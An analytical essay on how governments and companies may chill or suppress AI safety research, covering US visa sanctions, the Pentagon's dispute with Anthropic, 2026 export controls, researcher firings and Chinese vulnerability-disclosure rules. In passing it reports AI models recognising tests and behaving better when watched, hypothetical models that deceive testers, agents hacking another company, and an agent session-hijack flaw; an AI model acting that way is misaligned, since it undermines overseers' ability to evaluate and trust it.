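In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who were "responsible for, or complicit in," the censorship of Americans. The examples in the department's internal memorandum mostly concerned officials, such as those who threaten to arrest people for posts on American platforms. In December the department extended the policy to a line of work. WBHM's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing ‘censorship’* describes a memo that told consular staff to check H-1B visa applicants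 for involvement in activities including fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety, the industry's name for protecting users from abuse. Technology companies use H-1B visas to hire skilled foreigners.

On December 23 Rubio barred five people from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. DW reported that a State Department official called him the "mastermind" of the EU's main law on online platforms. The other four worked for private organisations. One of them, Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was a lawful permanent resident. He learned without advance warning that he was deportable, and went to court to avoid detention.

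Most of these people study social media, not the dangers of frontier models. But the wording of the December memo could easily apply to AI safety staff. Someone who tests whether a chatbot refuses to help harass a classmate may well have "trust and safety" on her CV, and many AI researchers in the United States need visas.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 individual and organisational members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. According to its evidence, foreign members refused to put their names on the coalition's annual report, asked it to remove them from its website and stopped signing in at events. Some living in the United States skipped a 2025 meeting in Berlin because they feared they would not be able to return. An academic at Notre Dame swore that she censored her own writing and weighed the risk of detention before accepting invitations to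 speak, even within the country.

The government replied that people had made voluntary choices based on subjective fear. Its lawyer said that someone with no foreign government ties who merely advocated content moderation had nothing to fear. Judge James Boasberg found that the December cases contradicted this, since the government had not linked the four private individuals to any use of foreign state power. He also noted that the department had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations and had said it was ready to add more names. In the model's terms, the coalition's members had good reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

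Radsch (2026) adds in *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio District Court* that people have told her they avoid the subject for fear of retaliation. She belongs to the coalition, and the sworn statements also come from its side of the case. But some of what the statements describe, such as the withdrawn names and cancelled events, can be checked.

On July 14, 2026, Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably punished one side of a public debate. He did not rule on any individual visa, and he accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. According to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a case page kept by the coalition's lawyers, the parties were still arguing in the autumn over what his order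 covers. A researcher deciding whether to take a job in the United States would be unwise to rely on the order yet.

### AI safety researchers

There is no documented case in 2026 of the American or British government sanctioning an AI safety researcher because of a safety finding. The White House's removal of Collin Burns from CAISI comes closest. It was probably a career sanction, but the likely reason was his association with Anthropic.

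This lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. The field is small, an agency can decline to renew a contract without telling anyone, and a researcher who wants another government job has good reason not to complain. An authority would also have few people to punish if fear had already kept researchers quiet.

The clearest reported sanctions against AI safety researchers in 2026 came from a company. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in October for what the company called a breach of trust, after they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. They had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that was also investigating.

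The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives both sides. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. Balesni says the company implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI denies firing the three for raising safety concerns. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did. But the three wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the firings had frightened their former colleagues, and an unexplained dismissal for talking to an outside evaluator could easily frighten people.

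Neither side has described any government involvement. Companies can also silence former staff with agreements that forbid them to criticise the company. A government institute that depends on company employees for information may learn less as a result, even if no official has threatened anyone.

### What surveys and publication records show

The largest survey of government scientists under restrictive speech rules comes from Canada. Under Prime Minister Stephen Harper, federal scientists often needed approval from communications staff before they could talk to journalists. In June 2013 their union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, invited 15,398 of them to take the survey, and 4,069 did. It published the results as *The Big Chill*.

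In the survey, 90% said they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 86% thought they would face censure or retaliation if they publicly shared concerns about a departmental decision that might harm public health, safety or the environment. Fewer had experienced control directly. Managers or public relations staff had stopped 37% from answering a question from the public or the media in the previous five years, and 24% had been asked to leave out or alter technical information for non-scientific reasons.

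The gap between 90% and 37% is a poor measure of the chilling effect, because a scientist who knows that the rules require approval can accurately say that she may not speak freely, whether or not she is afraid. The union was also in conflict with the government, and only 26% of those it invited replied, probably including a disproportionate share of the unhappy ones. Still, even if none of the others would have agreed, the 90% represents almost a quarter of everyone invited. The reports of altered information are more useful because they concern events. They come from nearly 1,000 people, or about 6% of those invited.

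A new government relaxed the rules in late 2015. When the union repeated the survey in 2017, 53% still said they could not speak freely. The drop from the earlier survey suggests that the answers depended on policy, not just on a general dislike of management. But the 53% also suggests that fear or habit can outlast the rule that caused it.

The research on Chinese-American scientists comes closer to measuring the effect of sanctions. From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. Prosecutors charged a number of academics under it, often with failing to disclose ties to China, and several cases collapsed. They dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest.

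For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. The survey had no comparison group, and an advocacy group circulated it, so worried scientists were probably more likely to answer.

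In 2021, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li surveyed 1,949 scientists with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. About 51% of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. Among scientists who had recently worked with colleagues in China, 20% of those of Chinese descent had ended or suspended a project early, compared with 12% of the others. The difference in behaviour was much smaller than the difference in fear, which is a good reason not to use surveys of fear to measure how much research was lost.

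Publication records avoid some of these problems. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) studied the National Institutes of Health's investigations into researchers' foreign ties, which began in 2018. They compared American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with others who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. After the investigations began, the first group's output declined relative to the second's, especially when measured by citations. This is better evidence than self-report because the scientists did not know their records would be studied. But American and Chinese science were also separating for other reasons, and the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently.

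All of this evidence bears only indirectly on AI safety. The China Initiative concerned hidden foreign ties, so a scientist could reduce her risk by dropping a collaborator and still publish whatever she found. A government that punished scientists for their findings would put direct pressure on what they publish. This could affect the public record more, but nobody has measured the effect.

Unwritten papers are hard to count because they leave no record. If an evaluator drops a question before running a test, there is no report to list as suppressed, and she may later convince herself that the question was uninteresting. Researchers can compare a threatened group with a similar unthreatened one, as Jia and colleagues did, but few people work in AI testing and there is no obvious group to compare them with.

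Anonymous surveys will not show how many researchers at a small institute drop findings out of fear. A list experiment, for example, asks half the respondents how many of four harmless statements are true of them. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have dropped a finding because I feared the consequences". If the second group's average is 0.3 higher, about 30% have probably dropped a finding, and no individual has admitted it. But with 100 staff split into two groups, the margin of error would typically be about 40 percentage points, so the result would reveal almost nothing about the institute.

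### The case for clearances and discipline

A government has good reasons to decide whom it trusts with secrets, and it cannot wait for proof of betrayal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union for years before he confessed in 1950. Wrongly refusing a clearance deprives one person of a job or an opportunity, while wrongly granting one may let an enemy learn how to break into a power grid. This justifies refusing people on evidence that would never convict them in court, and judges are badly placed to second-guess an agency's prediction about who might betray secrets.

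The argument for disciplining leaks is also strong in AI testing. Companies voluntarily give CAISI and UK AISI access to their unreleased models. If a tester gave a journalist the method for removing a model's safeguards, attackers could use it, and every company would have a reason to withdraw access. If they did, the public would learn less about dangerous models. A leaker also decides alone what the public should know, and may be wrong about the science.

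Discipline of this kind need not silence much legitimate speech. In the model, researchers stop speaking when they raise their estimate of the risk to themselves. If the rule is known, the breach is stated and the accused has a chance to reply, honest colleagues can see that the punishment does not concern them. The harder cases are those in which a tester tries every internal route and then leaks only the conclusion that a system is dangerous. Punishing her upholds the institute's promises to companies, but it also teaches everyone else that the conclusion must stay secret.

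In its order against Krebs, the White House revoked his clearance and then told officials to review his years in government for misconduct, including any mishandling of classified information. Usually the review comes first. The White House did not claim to have found a leak, so others could not avoid the same treatment by guarding secrets more carefully.

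## How private ownership changes the state's leverage

The White House could suspend security clearances at SentinelOne, but it could not order the company to dismiss Chris Krebs. Similarly, no American law lets the president choose who runs safety research at companies that build frontier models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Their researchers do not work for the government, so *Garcetti* gives officials no power over what they say, and an official who wanted to silence one would need a statute or a court order.

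Researchers at private laboratories can also move to a rival. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable systems, resigned, wrote publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. A CAISI tester who resigns has no similar institute to join in the United States. But a researcher who leaves a company can't take the unreleased model or the test records, so her finding may stay there. Moving is harder in Britain. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff there to noncompete agreements lasting up to a year.

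### What a government can still use

Officials who dislike what a supplier publishes can decline to renew its government contracts. Anthropic, for example, won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court gave contractors the same kind of protection that public employees have under *Pickering*. A contractor that loses government work over a published finding can therefore sue, though it may not win.

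Classified work also gives the government leverage over a company. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before the Pentagon let it support classified projects, and courts seldom question a decision to withdraw such approval. The government can use export licensing to cut a company off from foreign customers and from its own foreign staff. Testing before release is voluntary under the executive order of June 2, but through it officials may learn of a flaw before the public does and can ask the company not to disclose it.

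An official can put pressure on a company with any of these powers without formally exercising them. If the official mentions a pending licence in a phone call about a forthcoming paper and the company withholds the paper, the company has no written order to appeal, and the public sees only that the paper never came out.

### The law on informal pressure

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that a Rhode Island commission had acted unconstitutionally by pressuring a distributor to stop selling books that no court had found obscene. The commission, created to protect young people from corrupting books, sent him lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited to ask what he had done about the lists, and he stopped selling the books. The commission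 said that it only gave advice and couldn't punish anyone. The Court replied that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" from public officers, and that in practice the lists had stopped the books from circulating.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) gave courts a clearer test for unlawful government pressure on speech. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show that an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone and authority over the listener, whether the listener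 felt threatened and whether the official mentioned consequences. Officials may still criticise a company and try to persuade it. The association gained little from its victory, because in July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The Court dismissed their case 6 to 3 for lack of proof, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The users needed to show that a particular official's pressure, rather than the platform's own policy, had probably led to the removal of their posts. To get an injunction, they also needed to show a substantial risk that it would happen again. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had started doing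 so before much of the pressure began.

Officials can hide their role in suppressing research more easily at a private company than at a government institute, where a superior who blocks a report is plainly acting for the state. Suppose an official tells a company to think about its export licence before it publishes a paper on deception. If the company kept a record of the call, it would have a strong claim under *Vullo*, but it might shelve the paper to protect its licence rather than sue. The researcher who wrote the paper would then have to show, as in *Murthy*, that the official caused the company's decision. That would be difficult because the company could truthfully say that it had commercial doubts too.

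### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had never allowed the Pentagon to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted this until autumn 2025, when it asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's position came from knowing how its models behave and fail. Anthropic based its case partly on findings from its own tests, though the dispute did not concern a safety paper.

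On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the military. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on March 3.

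The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic sued under each law on March 9, in a federal court in California and in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. It argued that the government had misread the statutes, punished it for its speech and denied it a chance to respond first. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting personally.

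In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The government's lawyers argued that the dispute was about contract terms, not speech. Lin cited *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument that pressure on business relationships had nothing to do with speech.

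Much of Lin's evidence on motive came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also claimed the company might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped this argument, and Anthropic showed it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

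The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act on September 25, by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions do not matter under this law. He found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) summarises his reasoning that the Pentagon had not retaliated during years of public advocacy, kept negotiating after Amodei published his warnings, and changed its behaviour only when Anthropic refused a contract term.

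Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress aimed the act at threats such as foreign sabotage and did not mean it to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Both rulings can be right about the law, because they concern different statutes. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Katsas's majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions on section 3252. The judges disagreed more seriously about motive. A customer can reasonably refuse a product that may not do what the customer wants. Katsas's account therefore explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the president told agencies with no military role to drop Anthropic too, or why Hegseth tried to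 stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with it. Lin ruled on those broader measures, and retaliation is the more convincing explanation for them.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin left the Pentagon free to do so.

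Anthropic remains under a narrower ban than the one announced in February. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but a permanent injunction from California blocks the broader measures. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the ban as an active obligation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

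### The release restrictions of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreign employees inside the United States. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Five Democratic senators recounted these events in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They wrote that the government at first cited an undisclosed security concern, which people later described as a narrow jailbreak.

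The Commerce Department apparently used an "is informed" letter, which it can send to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect without a public rule. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had skipped a process for consulting other agencies and the public. They also asked what evidence it had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and whether other models had the same capability (letter from Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). The last question matters most for judging whether security or favouritism motivated the order, because the weakness alone could not explain the order if a rival's model had the same weakness and stayed on sale.

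On June 26 OpenAI limited public access to its new model GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. Nobody has published what officials said in those talks. OpenAI may have agreed with them about the danger, or it may have wanted to avoid a repeat of Anthropic's two weeks offline. The senators asked for the legal basis for any model changes that officials demand informally, particularly when officials say an export control could follow if the company refuses.

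*Vullo* would be an imperfect basis for challenging this kind of pressure. Commerce clearly had authority over OpenAI and had just used it on a competitor, which would help show a threat. But *Vullo* protects speech, and a court might treat releasing a model as selling a product. OpenAI, the company best placed to sue, had also agreed to the limits.

The Pentagon's ban came after the government objected to limits on how it could use a model, and the June order restricted who could use one. Neither concerned a safety paper, and no official is known to have asked Anthropic or OpenAI to withhold research in either dispute. The June order still obstructed research, because foreign staff at Anthropic lost the right to use the models they worked on and outside testers lost access too.

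### What a company would consider before publishing

A company that discovers that its best-selling model deceives testers has to decide whether to publish the finding. Since June 2026, companies have known that officials can take a model offline the same day because of a single reported weakness. They have also seen the June controls lifted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested Anthropic's safeguards and found them very strong, so evidence of safety may help a company in trouble. A company that drew both lessons would publish reassuring results and hesitate to publish damaging ones.

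A small rise in the risk of a shutdown can be enough to keep a company from publishing a result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model earns $40 million a day, so an 18-day shutdown would cost $720 million. If publishing raises the chance of a shutdown from 2% to 7%, its expected cost is $36 million. A company that values the resulting customer trust at $20 million will stay silent, even though no official has spoken to it. But if the government is likely to find the flaw anyway, the chance of a shutdown might be 5% even if the company says nothing. Publishing then adds only two percentage points, or about $14 million in expected cost, so the company publishes. Independent testing can therefore make a company more candid even if the testers never publish.

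The Pentagon dispute also suggests that a company that warns candidly about its technology may give its opponents an argument for controlling it. In November, a think tank aligned with Trump urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic a rehearing and cited the company's own statements about the threat that frontier models pose, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. The argument is not improper, since a government should take such warnings seriously, but a company's lawyers will still have it in mind when they review the next paper.

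In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work on AI told the California court that the Pentagon's measures discouraged professional debate about the risks of frontier systems. But they had chosen a side in the lawsuit, and nobody has identified a paper that a company dropped because of the dispute. Anthropic kept publishing, but a large company with a national reputation and good lawyers can take that risk more easily than a start-up whose main customer is the Pentagon.

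Courts protect companies only if the courts act quickly enough. Lin's first injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal court. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so Anthropic could have won a lawsuit over them and gained almost nothing. Congress has also closed off most of the usual grounds for challenging export decisions.

### The owner as a second censor

The First Amendment restrains governments, so it does not stop a company from controlling what its staff publish. Companies have many legitimate reasons to do so, such as protecting trade secrets, giving engineers time to fix a flaw or correcting bad research, but they may also do it to protect sales.

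Current and former researchers at Google DeepMind told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the laboratory had made it harder to publish. It could delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic, and authors had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should appear. Some said management was reluctant to release work that made Google's Gemini models look bad. One said DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. Holding back unfavourable comparisons would be distortion in the sense used here, but an announced six-month delay for commercial research is not, since readers can allow for it.

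OpenAI has faced a similar complaint about economics. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of its economic research team had left, and that people close to the matter thought the company had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to jobs. Tom Cunningham, who left, told colleagues that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI said it had broadened its economic research. In an internal message, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that a company that deploys AI should build solutions to problems as well as publish papers about them. That aim is reasonable, but it can easily become a rule that bad news must wait for a remedy. Most research on jobs is not AI safety research, but a company that hesitates to say its product may put people out of work could also hesitate to publish research on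 its dangers.

A company can also keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it or to mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days the company released most former employees from the agreements.

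The secrecy of the terms did as much damage as the terms themselves. If outsiders had known about the terms, they could have discounted the silence of former staff. Instead, they may have taken it as a sign that former staff had no complaints about OpenAI. No government had this much influence over what OpenAI's former safety researchers could say. A government would probably not offer its own testers so much money to keep quiet either, though it can threaten them with prison where secrecy law applies.

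State pressure and commercial interest can reinforce each other. A manager who already wants to delay a paper that is awkward for the company needs only a hint from US officials to do it, and can later cite either the government's concerns or the company's, whichever sounds better.

### Findings that reach the public through companies

Private ownership can also increase disclosure, when a company publishes what a government has found but not released. The system cards for several leading models of 2026 described weaknesses discovered by UK AISI. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business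 day.

Such disclosures are valuable because customers learn about real flaws even if CAISI's superiors oppose publication. They also do the company little harm, since it can describe the flaw and the repair in the same paragraph. A finding with no known repair, such as a model's tendency to behave better when it notices a test, is harder to include in a document that accompanies a product launch. Some companies have disclosed such findings anyway. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised tests, which made its good behaviour in them harder to interpret.

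A system card is a weak substitute for an independent report, because the company writes it and decides how much of a tester's work to include. Readers can check a card against UK AISI's own publications, but not against CAISI's unpublished assessments. A government can also keep its findings out of system cards by classifying them or through the terms of its testing agreements. Such limits might explain CAISI's absence from the 2026 system cards that Transformer examined, or the companies might have chosen to credit someone else.

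### Directors from government and the White House accord

Private laboratories choose their own directors, but they often choose former government officials. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June and sits on its safety committee. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, the month the Pentagon dispute became public.

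A former NSA director knows how to protect a model from spies, which is a good reason to appoint him. He may also share his old agency's view of what the public should know, and he can pass on officials' wishes without anyone putting them in writing. No public evidence shows that Nakasone or Liddell has influenced a safety finding. Both owe their duties to their companies, and the president cannot dismiss them. Liddell's appointment did not prevent Anthropic's designation two weeks later. Directors may also influence Washington, since one with friends there can explain a laboratory's warning to people who would ignore its researchers.

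The White House gained a more formal role on September 29, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

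An outside auditor could make it harder for managers to suppress a finding, because someone they do not employ would know about it and could take it to the board. But the board could still keep it from the public. The accord also gives the White House a regular occasion to discuss safety with companies over which it has other powers. The accord is voluntary, and Anthropic may have welcomed the terms, since it had already been calling for stronger oversight. But it signed four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, and a company in its position could not lightly refuse a government that can take its product offline.

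### Does private ownership protect safety research?

In the United States, officials can't silence by order researchers at a private laboratory who have no clearance or secrecy agreement with the government. This is a large advantage over the civil service, where an employee whose superior shelves her report has no comparable right to publish it. People who want to keep safety research out of government hands often assume that a private laboratory is a refuge for it, and this protection is the most secure part of their case.

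The case for private companies as a refuge is much weaker when the pressure is indirect. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* forbid officials to coerce a company into silence, but someone has to be willing to sue and able to prove the threat. Anthropic did both, and won a strong ruling in California but lost in Washington on overlapping facts. The dispute shows that a rich and stubborn company can resist the government for a time. Most successful pressure will never reach a judge, so court cases are a poor guide to how often companies give in.

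Even a company under no pressure may prefer not to publish. Private ownership best protects a finding that embarrasses the government rather than the owner. If Anthropic found that a military system built on a competitor's model misidentified civilians, it would be free to say so and might have a commercial reason to. If it found the same fault in its own model, a government institute might well be more willing to publish than the company.

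Supporters of private laboratories can answer that having several of them makes publication more likely. If five companies each hold the same finding, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 67%, compared with 50% for a single state institute that publishes half of what it finds. Competition can lead companies to publish. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, and Anthropic reported that some of OpenAI's were too willing to help with simulated misuse. However, both companies had agreed to the exercise, and neither could examine the other's unreleased models without permission.

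The arithmetic also depends on the companies deciding independently, but they sell to the same government, answer to the same export office and have signed the same accord. The other four may benefit from a result that damages one company, and would then have good reason to disclose it, but a result showing that all frontier models deceive their testers would hurt all five, along with any administration that had promoted the industry.

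## State-directed systems and proposals for a national AI project

Most of China's leading AI developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are private companies like their American rivals, but private ownership protects their findings less in China. A Chinese company could not expect a ruling like the one Anthropic won in California, because Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The party can also influence a company from inside.

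### The party inside the company

Under the party's constitution, any workplace with three or more members must form a party branch, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In private companies, the committee usually has no such formal role, but officials can use it to convey their wishes without a licence, a contract or a letter.

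The state can also buy a special management share, often called a golden share, which is usually about 1% of an important subsidiary and can include the right to appoint a director. In 2021, a company part-owned by the internet regulator's investment fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots.

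Many Chinese AI safety researchers work at universities and state laboratories, where the Communist Party has more direct control over careers. The president of a public university works under its party committee, which decides on senior appointments. Security research is also tied to the party because China's *Cybersecurity Law* places cybersecurity work under party leadership.

Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, it generally has to file details with China's internet regulator, including its own safety assessment, which covers banned political content as well as other harms. More than 700 products had completed the process by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). The regulator publishes the names of the products but not the assessments.

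No public case shows officials using these powers to suppress a safety finding about a frontier model, though Chinese journalists would find it hard to report one. The evidence from software security is much better.

### The rules on software flaws

China's rules on software vulnerabilities, the flaws hackers use to break into systems, are the closest working example of a state controlling safety findings by law. Three agencies issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists the rules as still in force.

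Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out who has to do what. A company that supplies software or hardware must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. People who look for flaws in products face several limits on what they may disclose:

- They may not publish a flaw before the maker has acted to fix it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the flaw with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which then handle publication.
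- They may not release tools for exploiting a flaw or deliberately exaggerate its danger.
- They need the police ministry's approval to publish flaws during major national events.
- They may not tell anyone abroad about an undisclosed flaw, except the product's maker.

The authorities can fine an organisation that breaks these rules up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), close its website or revoke its licence. Anyone the police punish for illegally publishing flaws can't hold a key cybersecurity post for five years, and a criminal conviction brings a lifetime ban.

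The two-day rule requires companies to report to the ministry, but the rules only encourage outside individuals to do so, according to Duan and Xie. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) describes the two-day rule as binding researchers too, which is a common misreading. The difference matters less than it seems because a researcher has to work with the maker before publishing, and the maker then has to tell the ministry (Cary and Del Rosso, *Sleight of hand*, 2023).

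The industry ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency response centre. The centre's partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Cary and Del Rosso show that Chinese intelligence can get the reports, though it is harder to show what it does with them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rules were the likely reason. Cary and Del Rosso note that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

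Part of this system is ordinary good practice, since many security researchers elsewhere also wait for a fix before they publish. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, acknowledged this in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* and objected mainly to the two-day reporting requirement. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer rewards for reporting flaws, argued that any government office that collects unfixed flaws from every company becomes the best possible target for foreign hackers.

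The requirement to wait for a fix is public and applies to every product, so it is not distortion in the sense used here. The ban on exaggeration is more worrying because it gives a researcher a reason to understate a flaw she thinks is severe if an official might disagree. There is also evidence of unannounced control. Recorded Future, the security company that owns The Record, found in 2017 and 2018 that the Ministry of State Security had delayed listing important flaws in a public database and altered some records. People who relied on the database to protect their networks had no way of knowing this.

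### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

Log4j is a free tool that programmers use to record what their software does, and in 2021 a huge number of programs contained it. On November 24 of that year, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, privately reported a critical flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. An American computer scientist quoted by Asia Financial praised the way Chen disclosed the flaw and said Log4j's developers had a patch by December 6.

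The industry ministry heard about the Log4j flaw from a third party on December 9, according to Tech Newsday's *Alibaba Cloud Suspended In China Due To Failure In Reporting Log4j Flaw* (2021). On December 22, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information because the company had failed to report the flaw, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The ministry would then decide whether to resume the partnership.

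Alibaba Cloud probably did not break the written rules. The duty to report covers a company's own software, as the South China Morning Post noted, and Log4j belonged to Apache. The company did not dispute the penalty. It said it had not realised at first how severe the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time.

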